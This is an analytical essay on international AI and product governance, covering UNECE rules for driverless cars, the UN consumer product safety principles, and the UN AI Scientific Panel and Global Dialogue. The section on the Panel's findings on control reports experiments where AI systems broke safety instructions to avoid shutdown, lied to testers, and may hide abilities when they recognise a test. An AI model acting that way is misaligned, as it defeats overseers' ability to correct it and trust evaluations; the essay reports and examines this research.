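Suppose that in February 2027 a German company applies for approval of a driverless taxi without a steering wheel. The company first describes the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic in which the taxi can drive itself. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The company might choose the streets of Hamburg at up to 50 kilometres per hour, day and night, but never in snow. A narrow domain leaves the company with less to prove, but the taxi must still be able to stop safely if it starts snowing during a trip.

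The German authority examines the company as well as the taxi. Manufacturers need a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, reports that the system must have periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor might ask who can delay a software release and what happened the last time a test driver reported a fault.

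The company then submits a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the taxi avoids a cyclist who comes out from behind a parked van. To support it, the company could simulate thousands of versions of the encounter, repeat some of them with a dummy on a test track, and compare both with records from real streets. It must also show that its simulator is credible, because even a million simulated trips prove very little if the simulated tyres grip wet cobbles better than real ones do. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests before it decides.

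The taxi must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Some of the wording is absolute, such as a requirement Sidley quotes that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". But the draft set no maximum accident rate or other quantitative limit on performance. Japan's delegate told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

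That is a reasonable choice for a machine that meets many different situations, because a manufacturer could tune its software to any fixed list of tests. It also leaves a lot to the approval authority's judgement, which matters more under mutual recognition. If the German authority accepts a weak argument about cyclists, the approval is still valid in Japan. Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, said that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety", but whether that proves true will depend partly on the least demanding authority that issues approvals.

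In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's powers for approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive a vehicle. The United Kingdom answered that the clause covered only the authority that grants the approval. A later proposal, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the granting authority notify the others at least 30 days in advance, with time for review and a way to settle disputes. OICA and the parts suppliers' association opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share safety documents and a list of the territories where the vehicle complies. Under guidance for cybersecurity approvals, authorities should already upload information to a shared database 14 days before a first approval so that others can comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

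Once the taxis are carrying passengers, the company must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report the serious ones. Each taxi also carries a recorder for data on how the system drove. Reportable events include failing to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means coming to a stop when the system cannot continue. But in April 2026 SAE International, an engineering standards body, pointed out that the draft did not require a report if the vehicle stopped in an unsafe place, so a taxi that stopped on a tram line might count as having behaved correctly (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

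Suppose the monitoring shows that the taxis brake late for cyclists at dusk. The company tells the German authority, which can require it to correct the fault. Under Article 4 of the 1958 Agreement, if another country finds that vehicles do not conform to their approval, it alerts the authority that granted the approval. That country may also ban the sale and use of the vehicles until the manufacturer has fixed them. A compulsory recall comes from national or EU law, since the UN has no power to take a car off the road.

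The repair would probably be new software. According to a draft from the forum's AI group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining the AI that detects cyclists creates a new version of the system. The company would then have to validate that version and have it assessed again before sending it out under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates.

In Phoenix, the same taxi would need no approval under either UN text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the usual sense. NHTSA has instead begun to update its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. The planned chapters include safety cases and safety management, so the GTR may still influence American practice. Companies that want to sell abroad also have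 a commercial reason to follow it. Canada is more likely to legislate. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expects it to update its safety standards in the coming years.

### The second phase

The forum began planning changes before No. 185 had taken effect. The drafting group requested a second phase with at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Intermediate drafts would be due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The group scheduled its first meeting of the new phase for December 2026 in The Hague. A separate workshop led by Canada, France and Japan started in October to compare how authorities apply the rules. It could reduce the risk of lenient approvals if authorities are willing to discuss real cases.

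Some proposals deal with drafting faults. According to papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom found that No. 185 had some requirements with no matching way to assess them, and some assessments that matched no requirement. An authority could therefore lack a way to check whether a manufacturer has met a requirement.

Others concern cars that sometimes hand control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the car to suspend any films or games it offers as soon as the handover begins. The system would then give up control gradually and take it back if the person steers badly. These are fairly basic precautions, and it is a little surprising that the first version left them open to argument. In June, the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* had described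 the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

Japan has raised a technical problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. These systems can adapt flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive detailed maps. But investigators may be unable to see why the model made a decision, reproduce the decision or find the cause of a crash. If the taxi hit a cyclist, for example, investigators might be able to tell whether an older system had failed to detect her or misjudged her speed, but they might not be able to tell with an end-to-end model. Japan wants the group to identify the problems, consider special requirements and then amend the rules if necessary.

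### Guidance or rules on AI itself

No. 185 sets requirements for driving, regardless of the technology used. The forum has been much more hesitant to make rules for AI itself. GRVA began working on the subject in December 2020 and had a draft resolution with definitions and principles by November 2023. Delegates then spent two sessions discussing what to call it. Germany wanted it to have official status, and OICA supported a resolution to make it more visible. GRVA downgraded the text to a "guidance document" in January 2024, and in March Canada and the European Commission thought that a document that would keep changing did not even need an endorsement. In June the forum adopted it as *Considerations*, a title that implies little commitment. In it, UNECE recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment and respect data protection law. The document also contains the passage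 on updates to certified functions.

Carmakers wanted more official backing for AI guidance than some regulators did. This is probably because they would rather cite a document to an approval authority than guess what the authority will accept, particularly if the document imposes no duties.

In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a working group on AI. They argued that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but the authorities and their test laboratories had no common basis for auditing how the AI was developed. They also argued that general AI laws might not suit cars. The group would review existing research and standards, write guidance on good practice and then consider whether more was needed. The EU supported the proposal but insisted that the guidance should not prejudge whether governments later drafted binding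 requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). China and the United States also supported the group.

The one-year work plan proved too ambitious. In March 2026 the group asked for new terms of reference, and the European Commission questioned whether the new terms would still serve the governments that needed the work. Canada, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted the compromise, but Sweden said the forum would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI.

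By May the group had a draft that sorted the risks by stage of development and use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists risks including corrupted training data, gaps in testing, and conditions that change after the car goes on sale. The draft gives examples of good practice for each risk, which are useful to an auditor but do not define when a manufacturer has failed. Members had not decided whether to add an entry on human oversight and control, and they put that on the agenda for 14 December. The finished document is due at the forum in June 2027.

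The Netherlands proposed a middle way in October. Manufacturers would need an AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes, alongside their existing systems for safety and cybersecurity. Authorities would audit the company's procedures without having to test each AI product separately or approve every model update. This would save a lot of work, but it would rely heavily on the procedures being good. It also fits poorly with the 2024 text, which requires manufacturers to seek certification again when they significantly change a certified function.

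The EU's caution seems justified. Guidance can help authorities know what to look for, but they can refuse an approval only if the manufacturer has failed to meet a requirement. The forum is most likely to write such requirements for end-to-end driving, because Japan has already put it on the agenda for amending No. 185.

### Why agreement was possible

The existing treaties helped bring the rules into force, though they perhaps helped less with the drafting than one would expect. The drafting group and the cybercrime talks both got their mandates in 2019, and both took years to produce a text. The cybercrime convention is still far short of the ratifications it needs, but No. 185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so governments don't have to act for it to enter into force. General-purpose AI has no comparable treaty, and states would have to accept such a procedure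 before they could benefit from it.

A car is also easier to test than a general-purpose model. The taxi has a fixed task, defined streets and a human driver to compare it with. A frontier model may write software and answer medical questions, and its users will find tasks that its developers never considered, so no single human professional provides a benchmark for all its uses. Still, Japan's concerns about end-to-end driving apply to much AI outside cars, and safety cases, company audits and incident reports could also work for frontier models, at least for specific dangers. But most of the harm a taxi could do would happen on public roads, after approval, while a model could cause harm inside the company that is still developing it.

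Carmakers wanted common rules because they needed each country's approval before they could sell there. AFP reported that they feared a vehicle developed for one market could be blocked in another, and OICA welcomed a result that joined the two certification systems. The European Commission made the same commercial argument when it recommended a vote in favour. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model online can usually reach foreign customers without prior approval, so a worldwide approval scheme would add a barrier instead of removing one. That could change if national AI laws diverge enough that making separate versions for different countries becomes expensive.

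Commercial interest also helps explain why the United States and China could agree. The US Department of Transportation describes its work on automated driving as part of a race with China, yet both countries backed the GTR. It lets each government choose its own law, and it may help companies from both countries sell abroad. An agreement to limit AGI development would require each country to give up a possible advantage and trust that the other had done the same. A regulator can inspect an imported taxi at the port, but verifying AI development inside another country is much harder.

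## The 2025 UN principles for consumer product safety

Unlike cars in much of the world, most household products can go on sale without government approval. Authorities rely on makers to sell safe goods, and step in when a product turns out to be dangerous. On 15 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/119, *Consumer product safety* (2025), which contains the first UN principles for how this should work. The resolution is a recommendation to states and covers many of the same goods as UNECE's declaration on embedded AI, but it never mentions AI.

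### From UNCTAD to the General Assembly

The principles come from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which is based in Geneva, helps developing countries with trade and leads the UN's work on consumer protection. Its group of government experts on consumer law set up an informal working group on product safety in 2018, according to UNCTAD's *United Nations principles for consumer product safety*.

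In *Consumer product safety*, UNCTAD gives a rough estimate that 44% of UN member states, or about 85 countries, lack adequate legal frameworks for product safety. *All People Have The Right to Safe Products* (Griffin, 2026) quotes another UNCTAD statement that these states lack legal frameworks, without the word "adequate". The difference matters because a country with a weak law may only need to amend it, while a country with none has to write one.

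In July 2025 UNCTAD convened a UN conference on competition and consumer protection. Brazil, Costa Rica, Peru, South Africa, Spain and Sweden sponsored the draft principles, and the conference adopted them by consensus. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, approved the draft on 12 November by 171 votes to 2, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Israel and the United States voted against it and Paraguay abstained. A month later the Assembly adopted the resolution by 179 votes to 3, with Paraguay joining Israel and the United States in voting against it.

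### Why three states voted against it

None of the three opponents appears to have given a reason related to product safety. According to a machine-generated transcript, the United States explained its general approach on 25 November to the Second Committee, the UN's economic and financial committee. The US delegate said the country was disengaging from most of the committee's resolutions that year. The delegate argued that many of them recycled the same contentious issues, and that the UN was wasting resources on work with little impact instead of keeping to its core task of peace and security.

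Paraguay said at the same meeting that follow-up and review of the UN's 2030 development agenda are voluntary, and that it understands gender to mean only the difference between men and women. Neither subject appears in resolution 80/119, so these reservations hardly explain a vote against it. Israel does not seem to have explained its vote publicly.

The American vote probably had more to do with the Assembly than with product safety. All 41 resolutions from the Second Committee went to a recorded vote that day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, and the United States alone opposed one on reducing the risk of disasters. Griffin, who writes for the Consumer Federation of America, called the vote on product safety a missed opportunity and pointed out that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission is committed to many of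 the same principles.

### The nine groups of principles

The resolution's annex has 38 paragraphs in nine groups.

| Group | Main content |
|---|---|
| General principles | Products are safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; businesses have the primary responsibility |
| Regulation and standards | Governments write rules, promote standards and testing, and set policies for online sales |
| Authorities' responsibilities | Regulators can investigate, demand reports and act against unsafe products |
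| Risk identification | Regulators collect data from complaints, injuries, recalls, market checks and product reviews |
| Risk assessment and management | Regulators consider the product's design, its labelling and who uses it |
| Corrective measures | Businesses and regulators use warnings, repairs, recalls and bans |
| Information to consumers | Consumers receive instructions and recall notices, and can report problems |
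| Cooperation with businesses | Companies work with regulators and apply equivalent safety levels in every country |
| International cooperation | Governments share alerts, testing facilities and test results |

The principle on the maker's responsibility is weaker than UNCTAD's publicity suggests. UNCTAD's brochure *UN Principles for Consumer Product Safety* says businesses must ensure safety throughout a product's life cycle. The annex gives businesses the primary responsibility for supplying safe products, but its sentence on the life cycle calls for them only to "take safety into account" in design, quality assurance, production and supply. A company could do that and still decide that a better brake costs too much. The annex also uses "businesses" for everyone in the supply chain, without dividing the work between makers, importers and shops.

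UNCTAD's announcement also describes the principles as empowering authorities to order recalls, but only national law can give them that power. Under the principles, governments "should" give regulators the power to investigate and act, and the annex lists powers that this "may include", such as requiring companies to report accidents. A government could therefore leave out compulsory accident reports and still claim to follow the principles. The annex is firmer that authorities should have the power to order corrective measures when a company does nothing, or too little, about an unsafe product.

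The principles say that governments should ensure that online marketplaces take suitable safety measures, and that regulators may issue take-down and stay-down orders. A take-down order removes a listing, and a stay-down order also keeps it from coming back, perhaps under another name. UNCTAD cites an OECD study which found that 87% of recalled or banned products were still available online. The figure presumably covers only the products the researchers looked for, but it still suggests that many recalls fail to stop sales.

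For international trade, the annex recommends rapid alerts that identify the product, the danger and the measures already taken. If a product comes from another country or is also sold there, the two governments should exchange information and coordinate their response "in accordance with their national laws". The preamble says that safety measures should not restrict trade more than necessary. An exporting country that doubted a foreign recall could cite either passage.

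### Whether the principles cover AI

The resolution does not name AI, software or connected products. The closest it comes is encouraging governments to explore new technologies for enforcing safety rules, which concerns regulators' tools rather than the products they regulate. For risk assessments, it lists features of ordinary goods, including composition, packaging and assembly instructions.

The UN drafters could have borrowed better wording from the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, adopted in 2023. It makes cybersecurity and "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" part of the safety assessment when the nature of the product requires it. Perhaps the drafters wanted principles that a country without any product-safety law could use, and thought that general wording would last longer.

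The principles are worded generally enough to cover most AI products. The preamble describes consumer products as those that consumers are meant or likely to use, except food, drugs and medical devices. That includes a smart speaker but excludes an AI diagnostic tool, which UNECE's arrangement does cover. It is unclear whether a chatbot on a website is covered, because the Assembly asks UNCTAD to promote product safety in the provision of "goods and services", but most of the annex makes sense only for things that somebody can label, ship or destroy.

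The preamble also recalls the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. A regulator could use this definition to argue that a talking toy is unsafe if it frightens children or isolates them from their friends, even if it cannot physically injure them. Neither the annex nor UNECE's arrangement provides a way to measure such harm, and many older product laws deal mainly with physical injury.

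### A robot mower with a faulty update

Suppose a Chinese company makes a robot lawnmower that uses a camera and AI to steer around people. It sells the mower through an online marketplace to families in Spain and Brazil. In May it sends out an update that makes the mower work faster, but the updated mower often fails to recognise small children who are sitting still. A mower in Spain then injures a toddler, even though its motor and blades are working properly.

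The annex's test is whether a product is safe in "reasonably normal or foreseeable use or foreseeable misuse", and the preamble says products should not pose an unreasonable risk. The annex does not define a defect. This approach suits AI quite well, because the Spanish authority would only have to show that the mower is too dangerous around children. It would not have to find the error inside the AI model, which might be impossible.

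The company might answer that its manual tells owners to keep children off the lawn. But it is foreseeable that a toddler could wander onto it, and the annex lists children among the vulnerable consumers whom regulators may take into account. The company might also point out that the mower passed its safety tests. Under the annex, compliance with formal requirements should not stop an authority from acting on evidence of danger. This principle is especially useful when a product has changed since it was tested.

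Like UNECE's arrangement, the annex sets no threshold for unacceptable risk, but it lets the authority consider how many mowers are on the market and where people use them.

The company should act first, by removing the danger and coordinating with the authority. If national law requires it to report accidents, it should do so without undue delay once it knows about them. An authority may find it easier to prove when the company knew if the product is connected, because mowers that send collision records to the company's server would create a dated record of each collision. If the company had bought the vision model from a supplier, though, the annex would not settle whether the company or the supplier has to correct the model. The authority would probably pursue the company whose name is on the mower.

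As with the toy bear, restoring the old software would be quicker than collecting the mowers. The annex allows for this better than UNECE's arrangement does, because it lists repair among the corrective measures, where national law permits, "particularly when the risk relates to a part of the product". Software can reasonably count as a part. The company should also use the information it holds to contact owners directly, which is easy if they all have its app. If it recalled the mower, it should offer a free remedy such as a repair, a replacement or a refund.

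Withdrawing unsold mowers from warehouses would achieve little by itself, because a new mower could download the faulty update when first used unless the company had removed the update from the server. Mowers that went offline with the faulty version would stay dangerous until someone reconnected them. The annex does not specify who should check that a software repair has reached every machine, or who should test whether the repair has introduced a new fault.

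The Spanish authority should also warn Brazil. Its alert would need the software version, since two mowers that look identical could behave differently, but the annex lists only "the identification of the product". The company should provide equivalent safety in every country where it operates. This is demanding when it means collecting heavy machines from two continents, but sending a software repair to Brazil as well costs almost nothing extra. If the company refused, Spain and Brazil could block imports. China voted for the draft in committee, but its vote does not oblige it to make the company act.

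### The first year

The Assembly asked UNCTAD's expert group to make the principles a permanent item on its agenda, so governments will keep discussing them without having to agree to do so each time. It also asked UNCTAD to collect information on progress and report at the next UN conference on consumer protection and competition, though governments face no penalty if they have nothing to report. These conferences take place about every five years, so the report is probably due around 2030.

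UNCTAD launched a handbook on product safety at the expert group's session in July 2026, with funding from the European Commission. UNCTAD and European Commission's *From resolution to action* describes a workshop the two held to prepare the handbook while the Assembly was still considering the principles. The handbook is meant to help countries without a product-safety framework write laws and set up institutions to enforce them. It may have more effect than the resolution, because an official drafting a country's first product law needs more detail than the annex provides. It also gives the EU a chance to spread its own approach to countries that sell to it.

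AI came up at the July session mainly as a tool for officials. *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 02* (2026), an account of the day by the consumer group CUTS International, reports that working groups discussed how consumer authorities could adopt AI responsibly. A review of Argentina's consumer protection recommended more use of AI to make the administration efficient. The bulletin doesn't mention any discussion of AI as a hazard in products, or name any country that had changed its law to follow the principles.

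### Agreement or the absence of duties

Of the UN's 193 members, 179 voted for the principles and 14 did not. If UNCTAD's estimate is right, at least 71 of the governments that voted in favour lacked adequate product-safety law. The vote did not commit them to pass such a law, but their support may still have been sincere, since these are the countries the handbook is supposed to help.

Governments often refuse to support texts that are just as non-binding, so the absence of duties cannot explain the result by itself. On the same day, a resolution on international trade and development passed with 47 abstentions, and one against economic coercion drew 14 votes against and 38 abstentions. Argentina joined the United States in opposing several of the Second Committee's resolutions but backed the one on product safety in committee. Together with the consensus in July, this suggests that governments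 really agree that makers should answer for dangerous goods and that regulators should be able to remove them from sale.

The 179 states that voted for the principles have not shown that they would accept a duty to follow them. A treaty might require every state to pay for inspectors, or to order its manufacturers to repair goods they had exported. Negotiators would then have to replace "may include" and "in accordance with their national laws" with obligations, and a government with a large export industry would have much more reason to object. For AI, negotiators would also have to decide how often a product may fail and who has to test an update, questions they did not have to settle to get the principles adopted.

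## The UN's advisory bodies on AI and its Global Dialogue

Product rules apply to AI when somebody tries to sell it. The General Assembly has passed resolutions of principle on AI in general, including the most capable models, but has written no rules for it. It has also created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a yearly meeting where governments discuss what to do. States agreed on the panel and the meeting without a vote in August 2025, but by November 2026 they were split 79 to 57 over a text meant to support both.

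### The two resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, which the United States had drafted, by consensus on 21 March 2024. *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王, 2026), a reposted China News Service dispatch, reports that the resolution links "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to sustainable development and puts people first at every stage, from a system's design to its use.

China followed in July with resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries gain access to AI and build their own skills. *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that 140 countries backed it. The Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote too, so that figure is roughly the number of sponsors.

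The American resolution stressed trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one stressed a fair share of the benefits. Each government let the other's text pass and gave up little by doing so, because neither resolution set up an institution or gave any state a duty, and both left out military AI.

### What the advisory body recommended

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

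They did not recommend an agency, though the idea was widely discussed, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model. They thought governments first needed a common understanding of the risks, which a panel and a dialogue could start to build without a treaty. But they wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. One possible trigger was the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control. They also warned that if states waited for a threat to appear, the response might come too late.

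This order of work was reasonable in 2024, because inspectors need a rule to check against, and states that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on a rule. But it means the case for an agency depends on somebody concluding that the risks have changed.

### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

On 22 September 2024, days after the advisory body finished its work, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. A year later, in a speech titled *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". It is universal in that no state forced a vote on it, but it is not a treaty and creates no legal duties.

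The Compact committed states to the scientific panel and the dialogue, two of the advisory body's main ideas. The fund has moved more slowly. Guterres promised in his speech to begin consultations on it, and in July 2026 the Scientific Panel was still calling it a proposal.

States took another eleven months to settle how the two new institutions would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, and the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' press account of the meeting, includes statements made for two groups of states. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected help with building capacity and a real part in AI governance. Denmark, speaking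 for the European Union, said its priorities had been the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments.

The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it could easily have forced one. The same morning, it forced a vote on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it.

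### Who sits on the Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres recommended all 40, and the General Assembly appointed them together for three years, until 11 February 2029.

The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 countries, including France and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have one each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

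All members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. In principle, this protects members whose conclusions are unwelcome in their home countries, but it cannot remove all their ties to those governments and employers. During the debate on the appointments, the United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

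The need for such procedures became apparent when the Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, that everything in it was the minimum on which all the members agreed. But in the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The report's disclaimer does not identify the points on which members differed, so a government that dislikes a finding could suggest that it was one of them, and would be hard to contradict.

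### Evidence without recommendations

The Panel reviews existing research and does not test AI models. Its remit excludes military AI. It must produce an assessment every year, which it presents to the Global Dialogue, and it can publish briefs on particular subjects in between, such as its September 2026 brief on AI agents and loss of control.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". At the press conference on 1 July, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that doing so would make its work very politicised. Ressa argued that this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

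It is hard to present evidence without also giving advice, and the Panel gives advice several times. It writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuing dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists. These may all be good ideas, but they are closer to advice than to findings, and critics of the UN will notice that a UN panel is suggesting a role for the UN.

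The ban on recommendations matters most for whether to create an agency. The advisory body had thought that states might need one if AI became impossible to control. No UN body is better placed than the Panel to judge how close AI is to that point, and in July the Panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. But it is not allowed to advise states to start talks on an agency, so a government has to draw that conclusion and persuade others.

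### Findings on capabilities and control

Ressa said the members wrote the preliminary report, which has figures up to May 2026, in about a month and a half. The haste shows in places. The summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but later the report gives the start date as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. The slip is unfortunate because the Panel itself complains, with good reason, that too much of the evidence on AI comes from rich English-speaking countries. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

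Its first main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The evidence is mostly test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The Panel also cites measurements of AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser. METR, a research organisation, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. For the best agents, that length had been doubling every 6.6 months, and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

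These measurements have weaknesses, several of which the Panel itself lists. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores no longer show which is better. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, so they reveal little about how well an agent would run a hospital ward. Still, several different tests support the same conclusion, and memorisation is unlikely to explain all of their results.

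The finding on control rests on laboratory experiments in which AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and some have lied to the people testing them. Researchers design the situations to provoke this behaviour, so the experiments show that it is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

The Panel also reports that some models can recognise when they are being tested. It is concerned that a model might then hide dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone instructed it to. Volkswagen's engineers did something similar when they programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. If a model did this, a good result would prove very little. This is a worse problem than an authority faces with a driverless taxi, where the test may leave out some situations but the authority can usually trust what it saw.

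According to the Panel, adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The Panel suggests using people where uncertainty is high, where the task requires ethical judgement or where nobody can yet check the result automatically. This advice is more specific than UNECE's call for human decisions "wherever possible" in products.

AI may also speed up its own development. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents did better than human experts on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on tasks of eight hours. The Panel notes that models have improved since then. It also repeats reports that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. That figure is weaker evidence of faster AI research than it seems, because writing code is only one part of research and tedious code may be the easiest to hand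 over. Bengio told reporters that progress could stall next month or accelerate sharply, that nobody knew which, and that governments had prepared only for the slower case.

### Findings on power and daily life

The Panel found that a few companies in very few countries control the most capable AI. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Some steps in the production of AI chips depend on a single company. These figures are among the report's most reliable, although the computing shares leave out any clusters kept secret.

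Ownership of the models matters because the owners also decide how to test them and who may use them. The Panel's main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Within weeks, such models found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use that ability as easily as a defender. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, which was probably wise, but no outside authority had set the threshold or checked the company's judgement. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

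Many of the other findings concern ordinary uses of AI, where the evidence is better because researchers can study real users. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, those with a standard chatbot did 48% better at mathematics practice than those without AI. Those with a tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better. When the researchers later tested what the pupils had learned, the group with the standard chatbot did worse than expected, and the tutoring version reduced this harm. The trial supports one of the Panel's recurring themes, that the design of a product can matter more than access to it.

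The evidence on jobs is weaker than the Panel suggests. The Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure is for young people in particular occupations, while the Danish data cover workers more broadly, so the results could differ because of the workers studied as much as because of the country.

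The Panel also lists socially interactive AI toys as an area of growing concern because of risks to children's privacy and emotional development. UNECE's arrangement and the Assembly's product-safety principles leave regulators to work out how to measure such harm, and a later report or brief could help them do so.

### The climate panel and the other AI report

People often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. At the July press conference, a reporter from the news agency AFP used the comparison as a criticism. She argued that the IPCC's decades of explaining the science had not worked until its experts began telling governments what to do.

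Like the AI Panel, the IPCC is not supposed to prescribe policy. Its scientists give advice as individuals, and Bengio said that he and Ressa do the same. The two bodies differ more in the role of governments. The IPCC's members are governments, and their delegates approve the summary of each major report line by line. This is slow and leads to arguments over wording, which Bengio gave as a reason for keeping the AI Panel's science separate from its politics. But governments that have approved a sentence find it hard to dispute later. No government has approved anything in the AI Panel's report, so any of them can ignore it without contradicting itself.

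The AI Panel works far faster than the IPCC, which takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. A report on AI that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published. However, the AI Panel depends on companies for much of the information it wants, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures themselves.

A scientific body also achieves more when negotiators need its findings. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, shortly before states began negotiating the climate convention they adopted in 1992. Nobody is negotiating an AI treaty on the basis of the Panel's findings. If talks did begin, the Panel could probably provide definitions and an agreed account of the risks, and would matter much more than it does now.

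Governments had commissioned a similar review before the UN did. They requested it at a 2023 AI summit in the United Kingdom, and it became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. According to the British government's page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim version came first, and the full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France. The report covers the safety of the most advanced systems. The UN Panel, whose members were elected by the Assembly, covers that as well as farming, schools, languages and human rights.

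The overlap is largest on loss of control, where both reviews draw on much of the same research. Even the Panel's central idea comes from the earlier report. This is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments have to decide before the evidence is complete because waiting for it may mean missing their chance to act. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation. The duplication is still of some use to a government that had no part in the summits and would give more attention to a UN report. It must be a burden for experts who work on both, and it would make sense for the Panel to cite the other report on technical safety and focus on subjects that nobody else covers.

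### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

Under Resolution 79/325, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York and alongside other UN events, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Each meeting has speeches by senior government representatives, a presentation by the Panel and thematic discussions. All member states can attend. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part if they register, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains.

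The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Organisations, governments and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement. The four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Some 190 governments were entitled to speak over the two days, which left little time for negotiation.

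Ressa had told reporters a few days earlier that "the prescribing" would happen in Geneva, where the Panel would hand its report to the states, but no prescribing took place there. According to IISD, an institute that reports on UN meetings, Guterres outlined four priorities (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency), and participants stressed cooperation based on science. IISD mentions no agreed text and no commitment by any government or company. Guterres later developed his ideas into a proposal for a risk framework on his own initiative.

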